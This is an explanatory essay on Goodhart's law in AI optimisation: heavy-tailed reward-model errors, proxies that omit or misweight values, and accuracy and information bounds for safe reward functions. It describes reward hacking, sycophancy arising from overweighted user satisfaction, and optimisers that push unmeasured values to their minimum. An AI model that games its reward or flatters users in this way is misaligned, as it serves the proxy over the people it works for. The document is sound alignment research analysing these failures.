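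Suppose the original model exceeds any score x ≥ 1 with probability 1/x³, so it scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A policy that does so once in 10,000 attempts has an average score 150 points higher, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.003 nats. Even with β = 1,000, the penalty would subtract only about 3 points from that gain. If the score instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1, raising the average by 150 would require a KL divergence of at least about 145 nats.

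The new policy behaves like the original model 9,999 times out of 10,000, so its ordinary work is no better. The rare exceptions can't raise the average true value much either, if the true value is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that the average of a light-tailed quantity must return to its original level as the KL divergence approaches zero. The score can therefore rise without limit while the true value stays where it was. This holds even if V and X are not independent. The result also applies to language models, because the score depends only on the finished text and every reweighting of the possible texts corresponds to some policy.

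Such policies exist, but training may never produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true value might still rise. Capping the score would rule out the theorem's extreme policies, but it can introduce other errors. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

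They also offer a more hopeful theorem for light tails. If V and X are independent, both have tails lighter than exponential, and V has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Exponential tails are too heavy for this result. If the error is exponential with mean 1, there is no best policy when β is 1 or less, because the score can always rise by more than the penalty.

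### Looking for heavy tails in reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Starling also scored 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on the random sequences looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on Llama's sequences. Starling's scores on the random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that might have indicated a heavy tail.

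Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched directly for sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary text, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Making Llama produce it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. In the theorem, by contrast, a model can reach enormous scores with very little divergence.

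Later work partly supports the finding. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on answers to competition mathematics questions. The full score distributions were irregular, but the top fifth of scores followed a normal curve in all nine additional cases checked.

However, these tests measured the distribution of the score U, while the theorems concern the error X. A light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed, since a heavy tail in X would be missing from U only if a heavy tail in V cancelled it. The search also covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

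Tails are hard to estimate. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that the 2024 tests did not fit a standard tail model or check whether the estimate was stable. Zhou measured the tails of toxicity scores using the tail index, which is zero for exponential-like tails and positive for heavy ones. Adding noise to a language model seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was only 0.009 with 30,000. Scores confined to the range from 0 to 1 also gave indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, which would normally mean very heavy tails. When Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, the indices dropped to around zero or slightly below.

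### A one-in-a-million error

The shape of the tail matters less if the optimiser never reaches it, and a tail that looks safe can still contain a disastrous error. Suppose V is standard normal and X, independent of V, is 100 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise.

| Fraction kept | Pressure (nats) | Share of kept options with the error | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% | 3.4 |
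| One in 100,000 | 11.5 | 10% | 4.1 |
| One in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 100% | 0 |
| One in 10,000,000 | 16.1 | 100% | 1.8 |

At first the proxy works very well. But when we keep only the top millionth, every option we keep has the error, and their average true value is no better than that of a random pick. If we select even harder, the error is the same for all the options we keep, so the score again separates good options from bad ones and the average true value recovers. The error never exceeds 100, so by Theorem 6 the average true value eventually grows without limit, but it does not get back to 4.1 until we keep only about one option in 15 billion.

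A proxy can therefore perform excellently in the limit and still fail at a level of pressure that somebody might really apply. Tests could easily miss this failure, because a sample of 30,000 options, the size of the largest in the 2024 tests, would have only a 3 per cent chance of containing the error even once. Gui and colleagues proved more generally that if true values lie between 0 and 1, a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores changes the average result of best-of-n by at most nδ. A one-in-a-million defect would thus shift the average result of a test with 1,000 draws by no more than 0.001, but it could ruin the best of a million draws.

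Conversely, a bad limit can be too distant to matter. One distribution that Gui and colleagues simulated, a Student-t with 30 degrees of freedom, is technically heavy-tailed, so the true value must eventually fall back to the average, but it was still rising at 512 draws. On real sets of AI-generated answers, with 32 per question, they found few failures caused by the top scores, all in code generation. This is good evidence about choosing among 32 answers, but we can't infer from it what happens when choosing among a million.

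### Weak, strong and benign

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law by the correlation between U and V among the top scorers. This correlation approaches zero in the weak form and becomes negative in the strong form. They also describe an "infinite" version, in which the average true value falls without limit.

By this test, normal errors produce a weak Goodhart's law. With variances of 1, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all options, 0.25 in the top thousandth and 0.19 in the top millionth. It falls because the top scores are bunched just above the threshold, while the true value at any given score varies as much as ever. The score therefore becomes a poor guide to which of the top options is best. Stricter selection still raises the average true value, which is 0, 2.4 and 3.5 in the same three groups.

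*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) added a "benign" category and based the strong and weak categories mainly on the average true value.

| Category | Correlation among top scorers | Average true value under strong optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
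| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Approaches its minimum |

The change of definition affects some verdicts. Suppose the true value lies between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of it and follows a power law, so large errors become rarer only in proportion to some power of their size. The correlation among top scorers then turns negative, so Goodhart's law is strong by the 2024 definition. But their average true value only returns to its baseline, so Goodhart's law is weak by the 2025 definition.

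Majka and El-Mhamdi also dropped the assumption of independence. If V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, the average true value above a high threshold t is about

t·(σV² + c)/(σV² + σX² + 2c).

When c = 0, the factor is the k derived earlier. They assume that V varies more than X, so the factor is positive whatever the covariance and the law stays benign. If X varies more, the factor can be negative. For example, it is −0.25 when V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5. But a negative factor means the proxy and the true value are negatively correlated from the beginning, and nobody would sensibly choose such a proxy.

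Heavy-tailed errors do much more harm. In the paper's second example, the true value is exponential with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and options with low true values tend to have larger errors. Above a threshold t, the average true value is about (η/t)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a higher b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, this average is about one ten-thousandth when b = 3 and one hundred-millionth when b = 5. The lighter tail gives the worse result because, in this example, it links a large error of a given size to an even lower true value. To predict how much harm a heavy tail will do, we need to know which options have the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

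### What independence hides

There are good reasons to expect errors to depend on the true value. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post gave the example of an expert who rates research proposals. The ratings may be reliable for ordinary proposals, but if proposals contained superhumanly clever manipulation, the ratings could no longer track their true value at all. Such errors would look nothing like independent noise. Thomas and Kwa also expected complicated plans to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. They noted that dependence can help too, since some very good work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check.

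Even normally distributed errors become dangerous if they vary more for bad options than for good ones. Suppose that good options are worth 1 and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while equally common bad options are worth −1 and have errors with a standard deviation of 2. A good option needs an error of nine standard deviations to score 10, but a bad one needs only five and a half. An option with that score is therefore about 50 billion times as likely to be bad as good.

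Gui and colleagues proved that when errors are normal but their spread varies with the true value, extreme selection ends up at whichever true value has the widest errors. In one of their simulations, the worst options had the widest errors, and by 512 draws selection gave a worse result than a random pick. In one failing case, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83. The benign result for normal variables doesn't cover these cases because it applies only when V and X are jointly normal, which makes the spread of the errors the same at every true value.

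*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies a similar analysis to questions with right and wrong answers. With enough samples, success depends on whether the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one, so the upper tails of the two score distributions matter more than their averages.

Removing errors from the best options can also do harm. In Kwa and colleagues' example, true value V is standard normal, and errors occur only when V is between −1 and 1, where they average zero and have a variance of 4. If every option had such errors, the average true value of the options that pass would grow without limit as the threshold rose. With the errors confined to mediocre options, nearly all the highest scores go to those options. The average true value then approaches 1, because options worth close to 1 need the smallest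 error to pass. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but with either limit the average stops growing as the threshold rises.

A proxy can be right on average at every true value and still lead to results far worse than random. Suppose positive and negative true values are equally common, and larger values are exponentially rarer in both directions. The proxy scores every positive option exactly. For a negative option with true value v, a coin toss decides whether the proxy adds or subtracts v² − v, so the error averages zero. When it adds, the score is v², so an option worth −10 scores 100. True values of 100 are so rare that practically every option scoring above 100 is one of these bad ones, and their average true value is about −11. Above a score of 10,000, the average is about −101. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that this kind of collapse is possible even if the errors have the same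 variance at every true value, as long as the errors' tail is thicker for worse options.

Dependence between error and true value could also explain why Gao and colleagues found that hard optimisation eventually lowered the true value. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, which should prevent this decline if errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that high errors occur alongside features people dislike, but they acknowledge that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails.

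El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated one way such dependence might arise. A recommendation algorithm adjusts its content when users ask for more or less of something, but users' tastes gradually shift towards what they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the true value had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true value was 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true value of only 986.

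*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the strong regime is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. The mathematics shows that an optimised plan can be much worse than a random one when large errors coincide with bad outcomes, even if the proxy is accurate on average and highly correlated with the true value. It doesn't establish how common the strong regime is.

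## What happens when values are left out or weighed wrongly?

A proxy can be wrong even without random error if the people who wrote it left out something they value or gave it the wrong weight. Large errors then tend to coincide with bad outcomes. If the proxy omits something that takes resources to maintain, an optimiser can raise the score by using those resources elsewhere.

Economists studied this problem long before AI researchers did. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. In their main model, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an agent's costs depend only on the total attention given to all tasks, so rewarding one task draws attention away from the others.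 They show that a fixed wage can then work better than rewarding only what is easy to measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a similar model of an AI system. The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people value, and each feature has a minimum. Raising any feature raises both the true value V and the cost, and only states whose cost is within a fixed budget are possible. The proxy U depends on only some of the features and rises with each of them. The optimiser moves from one possible state to another until U is as high as it can get.

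One example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

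Suppose that every feature has a minimum of 0, and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a true value of 16. True value rises at first as the system optimises the proxy. If the features in each pair change together, true value reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are at 0. True value is then 14.1, lower than at the start. Using the sum of any other two features as the proxy would lead to the same final value.

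### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a state, every unmentioned feature is at its minimum there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the optimiser has settled on a state in which an unmentioned feature, such as diversity, is above its minimum.
2. Lower diversity slightly. The proxy score stays the same, because it doesn't depend on diversity, but the cost falls.
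3. Spend the saving on a small increase in a mentioned feature, such as revenue. The new state is still within the budget, and its proxy score is higher.
4. The original state therefore did not have the highest score, so the optimiser would not have settled there.

The argument doesn't depend on how the search works or on the true value, including how much people value diversity. The philosopher Sven Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem therefore also covers a proxy that shares no features with the true value. Suppose people care only about x but use y as a proxy because the two are usually correlated. If x and y draw on the same resources, maximising y will drive x to its minimum, however strong the correlation was beforehand.

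Driving a feature to its minimum isn't always bad, because the feature might matter very little or its minimum might be tolerable. We therefore need a further assumption about the true value to show that maximising the proxy does harm.

### How far the true value can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem uses an assumption that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level v, the states that are within the budget and have a true value of at least v form a closed and bounded set (ignoring the features' minimums for now). This means the set includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity, so anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually reach a state that is either over budget or worth less than v.

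They proved that Compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy is potentially ruinous. For any level v, the true value will end up at or below v if a feature the proxy omits can fall low enough.

To see why Compactness has this effect, we call a state acceptable if it is within the budget and worth at least v. Because the set of acceptable states is closed and bounded, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, we can lower a feature the proxy leaves out and use the freed budget to raise one it includes, which gives a higher score than any acceptable state has. The optimiser must therefore move outside the acceptable states as it approaches the maximum score. This happens whichever features the proxy includes, as long as it leaves out at least one.

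The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, lists conditions that are enough for this result. An unmentioned feature must be able to fall far enough. Each feature must add to the true value, and use up resources, independently of the others, and each unit of a feature must use at least some fixed amount of resources. Returns must also diminish towards zero, so that each further increase in a mentioned feature adds less true value. Trading unmentioned features for mentioned ones is then worthwhile at first, but the optimiser continues after the trade starts to reduce true value.

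A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) first appeared, restated its theorem almost as a tautology in a published review, saying that moving arbitrarily far must do unlimited harm unless there is some way to move arbitrarily far without doing unlimited harm. The reviewer also complained that the result depended heavily on the assumption that value and cost rise with every feature, which the paper did not explain enough. This is fair, and the theorem is informative only to the extent that its assumptions about resources and value are realistic.

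### Worse than the best, or worse than before

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, each with a minimum of 0. True value is x + y, the budget constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. The best attainable state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. Each further unit of beauty given up adds less happiness, and the last adds only 0.08 units.

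Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting point. If the world starts at (3, 3), true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), true value rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness is too weak in the sense that it holds in both cases, even though people in the second end up slightly better off than if they had done nothing. It holds because it concerns what would happen if beauty could fall much further than its minimum of 0. If beauty could fall to −5, for instance, the final true value would be about −0.7.

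Compactness is too strong because it rules out any true value with a lower limit. If value cannot fall below some level, every state within the budget meets that level. The set of these states is unbounded, since lowering a feature always uses less of the budget and Compactness does not take the features' minimums into account. Yet maximising a proxy can surely do harm even if things can only get so bad. Neth adds that unlimited values cause separate problems for decisions under uncertainty.

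He shows this by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which squeezes every true value into the range between 0 and 1. All states keep their ranking, so the best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and maximising x still leads away from it. But Compactness no longer holds. It can't be what explains the failure, because whether it holds depends on the scale we use to express the true value.

Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that in every state with the highest attainable true value, at least one feature the proxy leaves out is above its minimum. Together with the first theorem, this implies that no state with the highest proxy score is among the best states. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, with the proxy representing only some of them. A good settlement would give something to at least one of the unrepresented people.

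Actual Balance compares outcomes with the starting point instead. It holds when some unmentioned feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. In the example, the highest true value without any beauty is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds when the start is (3, 3), which is worth 6, but not when it is (2, 2), which is worth 4. Minimal Balance holds from either start.

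| Condition | Result of maximising the proxy | What the true value must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Falls to any chosen level or below, if an unmentioned feature can fall far enough | A numerical scale, apart from its zero and its unit |
| Minimal Balance | Ends below the best attainable | Only which states are best |
| Actual Balance | Ends below the starting point | A ranking of states |

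Neth's conditions therefore suit people who doubt that anyone can measure value on a precise scale. For example, a department that keeps publishing more papers of less significance can judge that it was better off before without putting a number on the difference.

However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the argument's conclusion. The first theorem shows that the unmentioned features end up at their minimum, and Actual Balance adds that any such state is worse than the present. The argument is valid, but it is persuasive only if the present is good enough for that second claim to be true. Neth thinks it often is, because the world is at least somewhat balanced and there may be reasons for the way things are. That seems reasonable for a functioning university department, but it is less obvious where conditions are already terrible, since even a crude proxy might improve them.

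A ranking alone also can't measure how much we lose. On the squeezed scale, the fall from (3, 3) is from 0.998 to 0.986, which sounds trivial. Neth therefore brings back a numerical scale to define two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the best attainable true value minus the true value after maximising the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the true value at the start minus the true value after maximising the proxy.

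On the original scale, the ideal loss is 2.40 from either start. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 (a gain) from (2, 2). The ideal loss is useful for deciding whether to replace the proxy. If finding out and maximising the true value used up 1 unit of value, it would be worth doing, but if it used up 3 units, people would do better to keep the proxy. The actual loss is useful for deciding whether to use the proxy at all when the alternative is to leave things as they are.

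### The right features with the wrong weights

The obvious remedy is to include every feature. The theorem about minimums depends on some features having no influence on what the optimiser does, and even a little influence can change the outcome.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI agent that divides limited effort among several qualities of its work. The evaluation covers only some of these qualities and gives the rest zero weight. The agent partly shares its designers' true aims, so its weight for each quality is a mixture of the evaluation's weight and the true weight. Assuming that effort has diminishing returns, Wang and Huang prove that qualities outside the evaluation never get more effort than they should and generally get less, though they may still get some.

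For example, suppose that two qualities matter equally, that each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and that the evaluation covers only one. The best split of effort is half and half. If the evaluation and the true aims contribute equally to the agent's weights, the unevaluated quality gets 20 per cent of the effort, and total quality is only 5 per cent below its best. If the evaluation contributes 90 per cent, the unevaluated quality gets about 1 per cent of the effort and the loss is 23 per cent. An agent that cared only about the evaluation would spend nothing on the unevaluated quality, and the loss would be 29 per cent.

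Qualities can also suffer when the evaluation covers them but gives them the wrong weight. Wang and Huang use this to explain sycophancy in language models. If human raters struggle to tell correct but uncomfortable answers from incorrect but pleasing ones, the reward model will overvalue users' satisfaction relative to accuracy, and training will produce too much flattery.

Wang and Huang also state that a quality gets too much effort whenever its weight in the evaluation exceeds its true weight, provided that effort is equally productive everywhere. This isn't quite right, because effort is limited and each quality's share also depends on the other weights. Suppose three qualities each have a true weight of 1, and the evaluation gives them weights of 1.2, 5 and 0. With the same square-root returns and an equal mixture of aims, the first quality gets only 12 per cent of the effort instead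 of a third, even though the evaluation overvalues it, because the second quality gets most of the effort.

Cross and colleagues studied the worst that wrong weights can do. They call a proxy a "tradeoff proxy" if it rises with every feature that people value, and only with those, but may exchange one feature for another at the wrong rate. Their result depends on the Pareto frontier, which is the set of states where nobody can increase one feature without reducing another. They proved that, as long as the features can't grow or shrink without limit, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a true value of η or less. (Unlimited optimisation of such a proxy leaves the true value at or below η, whatever the optimiser or the starting point.)

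One half of the proof shows that a tradeoff proxy's highest score must be on the frontier. If a state is not on the frontier, some other state has more of one feature and no less of any other, so every tradeoff proxy gives that other state a higher score. For the other half, Cross and colleagues took any point on the frontier, including the one people like least, and showed how to construct a tradeoff proxy that peaks only there.

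In one example, an AI agent buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. It has been trained to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. With a fixed budget, it can make a few excellent meals or many poor ones. These compromises all lie on the frontier, as does the extreme where the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. Optimising some tradeoff proxy therefore leads to that extreme, even though the proxy always gives a higher score for more satisfaction when the number of meals stays the same.

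In Neth's example, the worst points on the frontier are the two corners, each worth 4.25. Maximising happiness alone already leads to one of them. So including beauty in the proxy doesn't improve the worst case at all, although the worst case now requires badly wrong weights. If the proxy is a weighted sum of the two features, we can calculate how wrong they must be:

| Weight on happiness, relative to beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
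|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 1.74 | 5.80 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on happiness reduces the true value by less than 3 per cent, and beauty disappears only when the weight is wrong by a factor of 19. This tolerance comes from the curved frontier. As the optimiser trades away more beauty, it gains less happiness from each further trade, so it stops at a compromise unless the weights are extreme.

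A weighting error loses much more value on a straight frontier, because the rate of exchange never changes. Suppose the true value is 2x + y, the proxy is x + 2y, and the budget is x + y ≤ 10. The best state is all x, worth 20, but optimising the proxy gives all y, worth 10. Under Neth's curved budget, optimising the same proxy would give a true value of 9.2 out of a possible 10.2. Even a tiny error in the weights can send the optimiser to the opposite corner of a straight frontier, but the two corners are then worth nearly the same.

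Other shapes give more extreme results. If one state is best in every respect, the frontier is a single point and every tradeoff proxy leads to it. At the other extreme, Cross and colleagues describe a tilted rhombus in which people's favourite state is one corner, their least favourite is the opposite corner, and both are on the frontier. A tradeoff proxy with the wrong rate of exchange can then lead to the worst state. This is possible only if the worst state has more of some feature than any state that improves on it in the others. Cross and colleagues consider both kinds of shape unnatural. In Neth's example, the worst state has no happiness and no beauty, so every other state scores higher and no tradeoff proxy leads there.

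### Features that support each other

All the results about omitted features depend on the assumption that lowering one feature frees resources for another. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that the most natural reading of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves no room for improving one feature without lowering another. Such improvements are common in the real world. For example, someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason could go back to bed, and a mediator could help two sides avoid a war that would hurt both.

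The model allows for some free improvements, because the world may start well inside the budget. At (2, 2), happiness can rise to 4 before beauty has to fall. But the budget is fixed, and once the optimiser has used it up, any further gain in happiness must reduce beauty. Free improvements may therefore delay the harm without changing where the optimiser ends up.

The end point changes if the proxy depends on a feature it leaves out. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes how economists distinguish tasks that are substitutes, where effort on one makes effort on the other harder, from tasks that are complements, where it makes the other easier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof fails if the features are such strong complements that sacrificing one no longer frees any resources for the other. A restaurant judged only on meals served can't let satisfaction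 drop to zero if unhappy customers stop coming.

We can add such a link to Neth's example. Suppose people can't be very happy in ugly surroundings, so happiness can never exceed beauty by more than 2. Maximising happiness now leads to (4, 2), with a true value of 6 instead of 4.25. The optimiser preserves some beauty even though the proxy leaves it out, but only as much as it needs to produce happiness. It still falls short of the best state, and if it found a way to make people happy without beauty, it would no longer have a reason to preserve beauty.

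The proof also requires a proxy that always rises with the features it includes. If the score stopped rising once happiness reached 3, a world at (3, 3) would already have the top score, and nothing would push beauty down.

Finally, these theorems describe only where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes to get there. Suppose an optimiser starts at (3, 3) and uses up the spare budget before it sacrifices any beauty. True value first rises from 6 to 6.58, and doesn't fall back to 6 until the world reaches (4, 2). By then, happiness has made 80 per cent of its possible gain. True value drops below its starting level only during the last 20 per cent, ending at 4.25. A weak optimiser might never get that far, and the results up to that point would give no reason to complain about the proxy.

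## How accurate must a description of values be before it is safe to maximise?

The proxies in the last section had known faults, such as a missing feature or a wrong weight, but developers rarely know what is wrong with a proxy. They can usually measure how often it agrees with people's judgements on a set of test cases, and they would like to know how much agreement makes it safe to maximise. Cross and colleagues imagined a training process that guarantees a certain accuracy and asked how strict the guarantee must be to exclude every catastrophic proxy. A proxy is catastrophic if optimising it without limit drives the true value to its lowest level, whatever the optimiser and the starting point.

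### One wrong state in a finite world

In the first model, the world has a finite number of states. The true value and the proxy both score each state from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). Training guarantees that the proxy is wrong about at most a fraction β of the states.

Suppose that people regard no state as perfect, so every true value is below 1, and that they don't value all states equally. A catastrophic proxy can then pass if β allows even one error. Such a proxy copies all the true values except that it gives the worst state a score of 1. That state alone has the top score, so every optimiser ends up there. The railway proxy that favours the crash is built this way. In a world with N states, excluding such proxies requires β to be below 1/N, and then only the true value itself passes.

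The two switches at the junction have four possible settings, so the error rate must be below 25 per cent. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so it must be below 0.1 per cent. Thirty switches have about a billion settings, so it must be below about one in a billion.

The requirement is looser if people regard some states as perfect. If M of the N states are perfect and the true value takes at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy exists only when β is at least (M + 1)/N. The maximum score is 1, so no error can make a bad state score higher than a perfect state that has kept its correct score. Some optimiser could then settle on the perfect state, so the proxy isn't catastrophic. A catastrophic proxy must therefore score all M perfect states too low and a bad state too high. If a tenth of all states are perfect, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10 per cent rules out every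 catastrophic proxy.

This guarantee offers limited reassurance because it still allows ties like the one in the railway example. If another tenth of the states are as bad as possible, a proxy can score them all at 1, and a Boltzmann optimiser that starts with equal weight on every state will end up in one of them half the time. The guarantee also depends on there being a maximum score. Without one, a reward model could give a single bad state a score of 2, and that one error would again be enough for catastrophe.

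### A thin spike in a continuous world

In the second model, a state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The true value and the proxy both vary continuously with the state and cover the full range from 0 to 1. Testers draw states at random from a distribution in which every individual state has probability zero. The guarantee is that the probability of the proxy differing from the true value by more than a tolerance α is below β.

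Cross and colleagues proved that some catastrophic proxy meets this guarantee for every true value and for every α and β above zero, however small. Their proof constructs one:

1. Start with the true value and trim its extremes slightly, by at most half of α. Every state stays within the tolerance, and none scores 1 any more.
2. Pick a worst state, b, and add a narrow cone-shaped spike that reaches 1 at b.
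3. Add a downward spike that reaches 0 at some other state, so that the proxy still covers the full range.
4. Narrow both spikes until a random test state lands in one of them with a probability below β.

State b now has the highest score, so every optimiser ends up arbitrarily close to it. The true value varies continuously, so it is close to 0 near b.

For example, suppose a state is a single number x and its true value is also x. The testers draw states uniformly and accept a proxy if its error exceeds 0.02 in fewer than 0.1 per cent of them. We can make a proxy by trimming the extremes by 0.01 and adding spikes with a radius of 0.0003 at x = 0 and x = 0.5. The spikes cover 0.09 per cent of the line, so the proxy passes. A Boltzmann optimiser with a uniform start reaches an average true value of 0.99 at k = 500. By k = 2,000 it is almost certainly on the spike at x = 0, and the average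 true value is practically zero. Between these two values of k, the KL divergence from the start rises from about 4 nats to about 15.

Thinner spikes take more pressure to reach. If the baseline gives a spike a probability of one in a billion, an optimiser needs at least 21 nats of pressure to reach it reliably. A search that mostly samples from the baseline might never find it, but a planner that can work out where the score peaks could go straight to it.

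Testing in the right place doesn't fully solve the problem. If the testers knew the worst state and checked only that one, no proxy that leads to it could pass. But a proxy with a spike right beside that state could still pass, and maximising it would bring the true value arbitrarily close to its minimum.

A limit on the largest error anywhere, like the one in the second section, would work better here, because even a thin spike is a large error. In a post about the research, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, Cross agrees that this would exclude the worst proxies but doubts that anyone could guarantee it, because a change in one tiny region can completely alter the largest error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar guarantee for sequences of actions, where the largest difference between two reward functions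 limits how much the total rewards they give any policy can differ. For example, if each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, an error of at most 0.01 per step adds up to at most 1, while the total reward could be as high as 100.

### How many bits a safe reward function needs

These theorems show that dangerous proxies exist, but developers might never end up with one. Marklund and colleagues make stronger assumptions and prove that maximising a proxy leads to catastrophe on average if the proxy carries too little information about the true reward.

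In their model, a designer sends an agent a message about the true reward. The message could be computer code or a set of human choices. The agent builds a proxy reward from the message alone, then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest proxy reward. The mutual information between the true reward and the proxy is the number of bits of information that one provides about the other. It can't exceed the length of the message in bits, so if a certain amount of mutual information is required, the message must be at least that long.

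As the second section explained, they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T between the contemporary value, which an agent can reach without any information, and the primordial value, which comes from competently maximising an unrelated reward. To stay at or above T, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) · [T·log₂(T/B) + (1 − T)·log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))] bits,

where B is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. To find p, take any outcome and suppose that an agent with full knowledge of its environment tries to bring it about. The agent's chance of success, averaged over the possible environments, is the outcome's attainability, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

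The expression in square brackets, the "KL factor", is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. It rises as safe outcomes become rarer. The other factor, 1/p, is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer must identify, because the agent may be unable to attain some of them. In the simplest case, each outcome has one of L labels, assigned at random, and the environment makes only the outcomes with one label attainable. The designer doesn't know which label that will be, so the proxy must rank a good outcome highest under every label. Information about the outcomes under one label doesn't help with the others, so the designer needs L times the KL factor in total, and L equals 1/p.

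With T = 0.5 and B = 0.01, the KL factor is only 2.3 bits.

| Baseline B | Attainability p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 million bits (0.29 megabytes) |
| 0.000001 | One in a million | 9.0 million bits (1.1 megabytes) |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 2.3 billion bits (0.29 gigabytes) |
| 0.000001 | One in a billion | 9.0 billion bits (1.1 gigabytes) |

None of these amounts would be hard to store or send, but collecting them from people could be expensive. If people convey their values by choosing between two options that someone else has selected, each choice carries at most one bit. The first row would then need at least 2.3 million choices, which is a large but feasible project, and the third would need at least 2.3 billion.

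### Does a coding agent need terabytes?

Marklund and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the requirement is too demanding to meet in practice. In their example, a coding agent maintains a company's software, and an outcome is the complete record of what the agent will observe, including users' requests, incoming data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data and that the designer might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

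But the number of bits needed to identify a safe record depends on the fraction of records that are safe, not on their length. If one record in a million were safe, about 20 bits would be enough to pick one out. With T = 0.5, the KL factor would reach half a terabyte only if just one of all possible terabyte-long records were safe.

Safe records might be that rare, since a random terabyte is almost certainly gibberish. Even if people demanded only that every byte be a printable character, fewer than one record in 10 to the power of 400 billion would qualify, and the KL factor would be about 90 gigabytes. Yet a designer could state this demand in one sentence. The formula gives such a large number because the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, no rule covers many outcomes at once, and the designer has to pick out safe records one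 by one.

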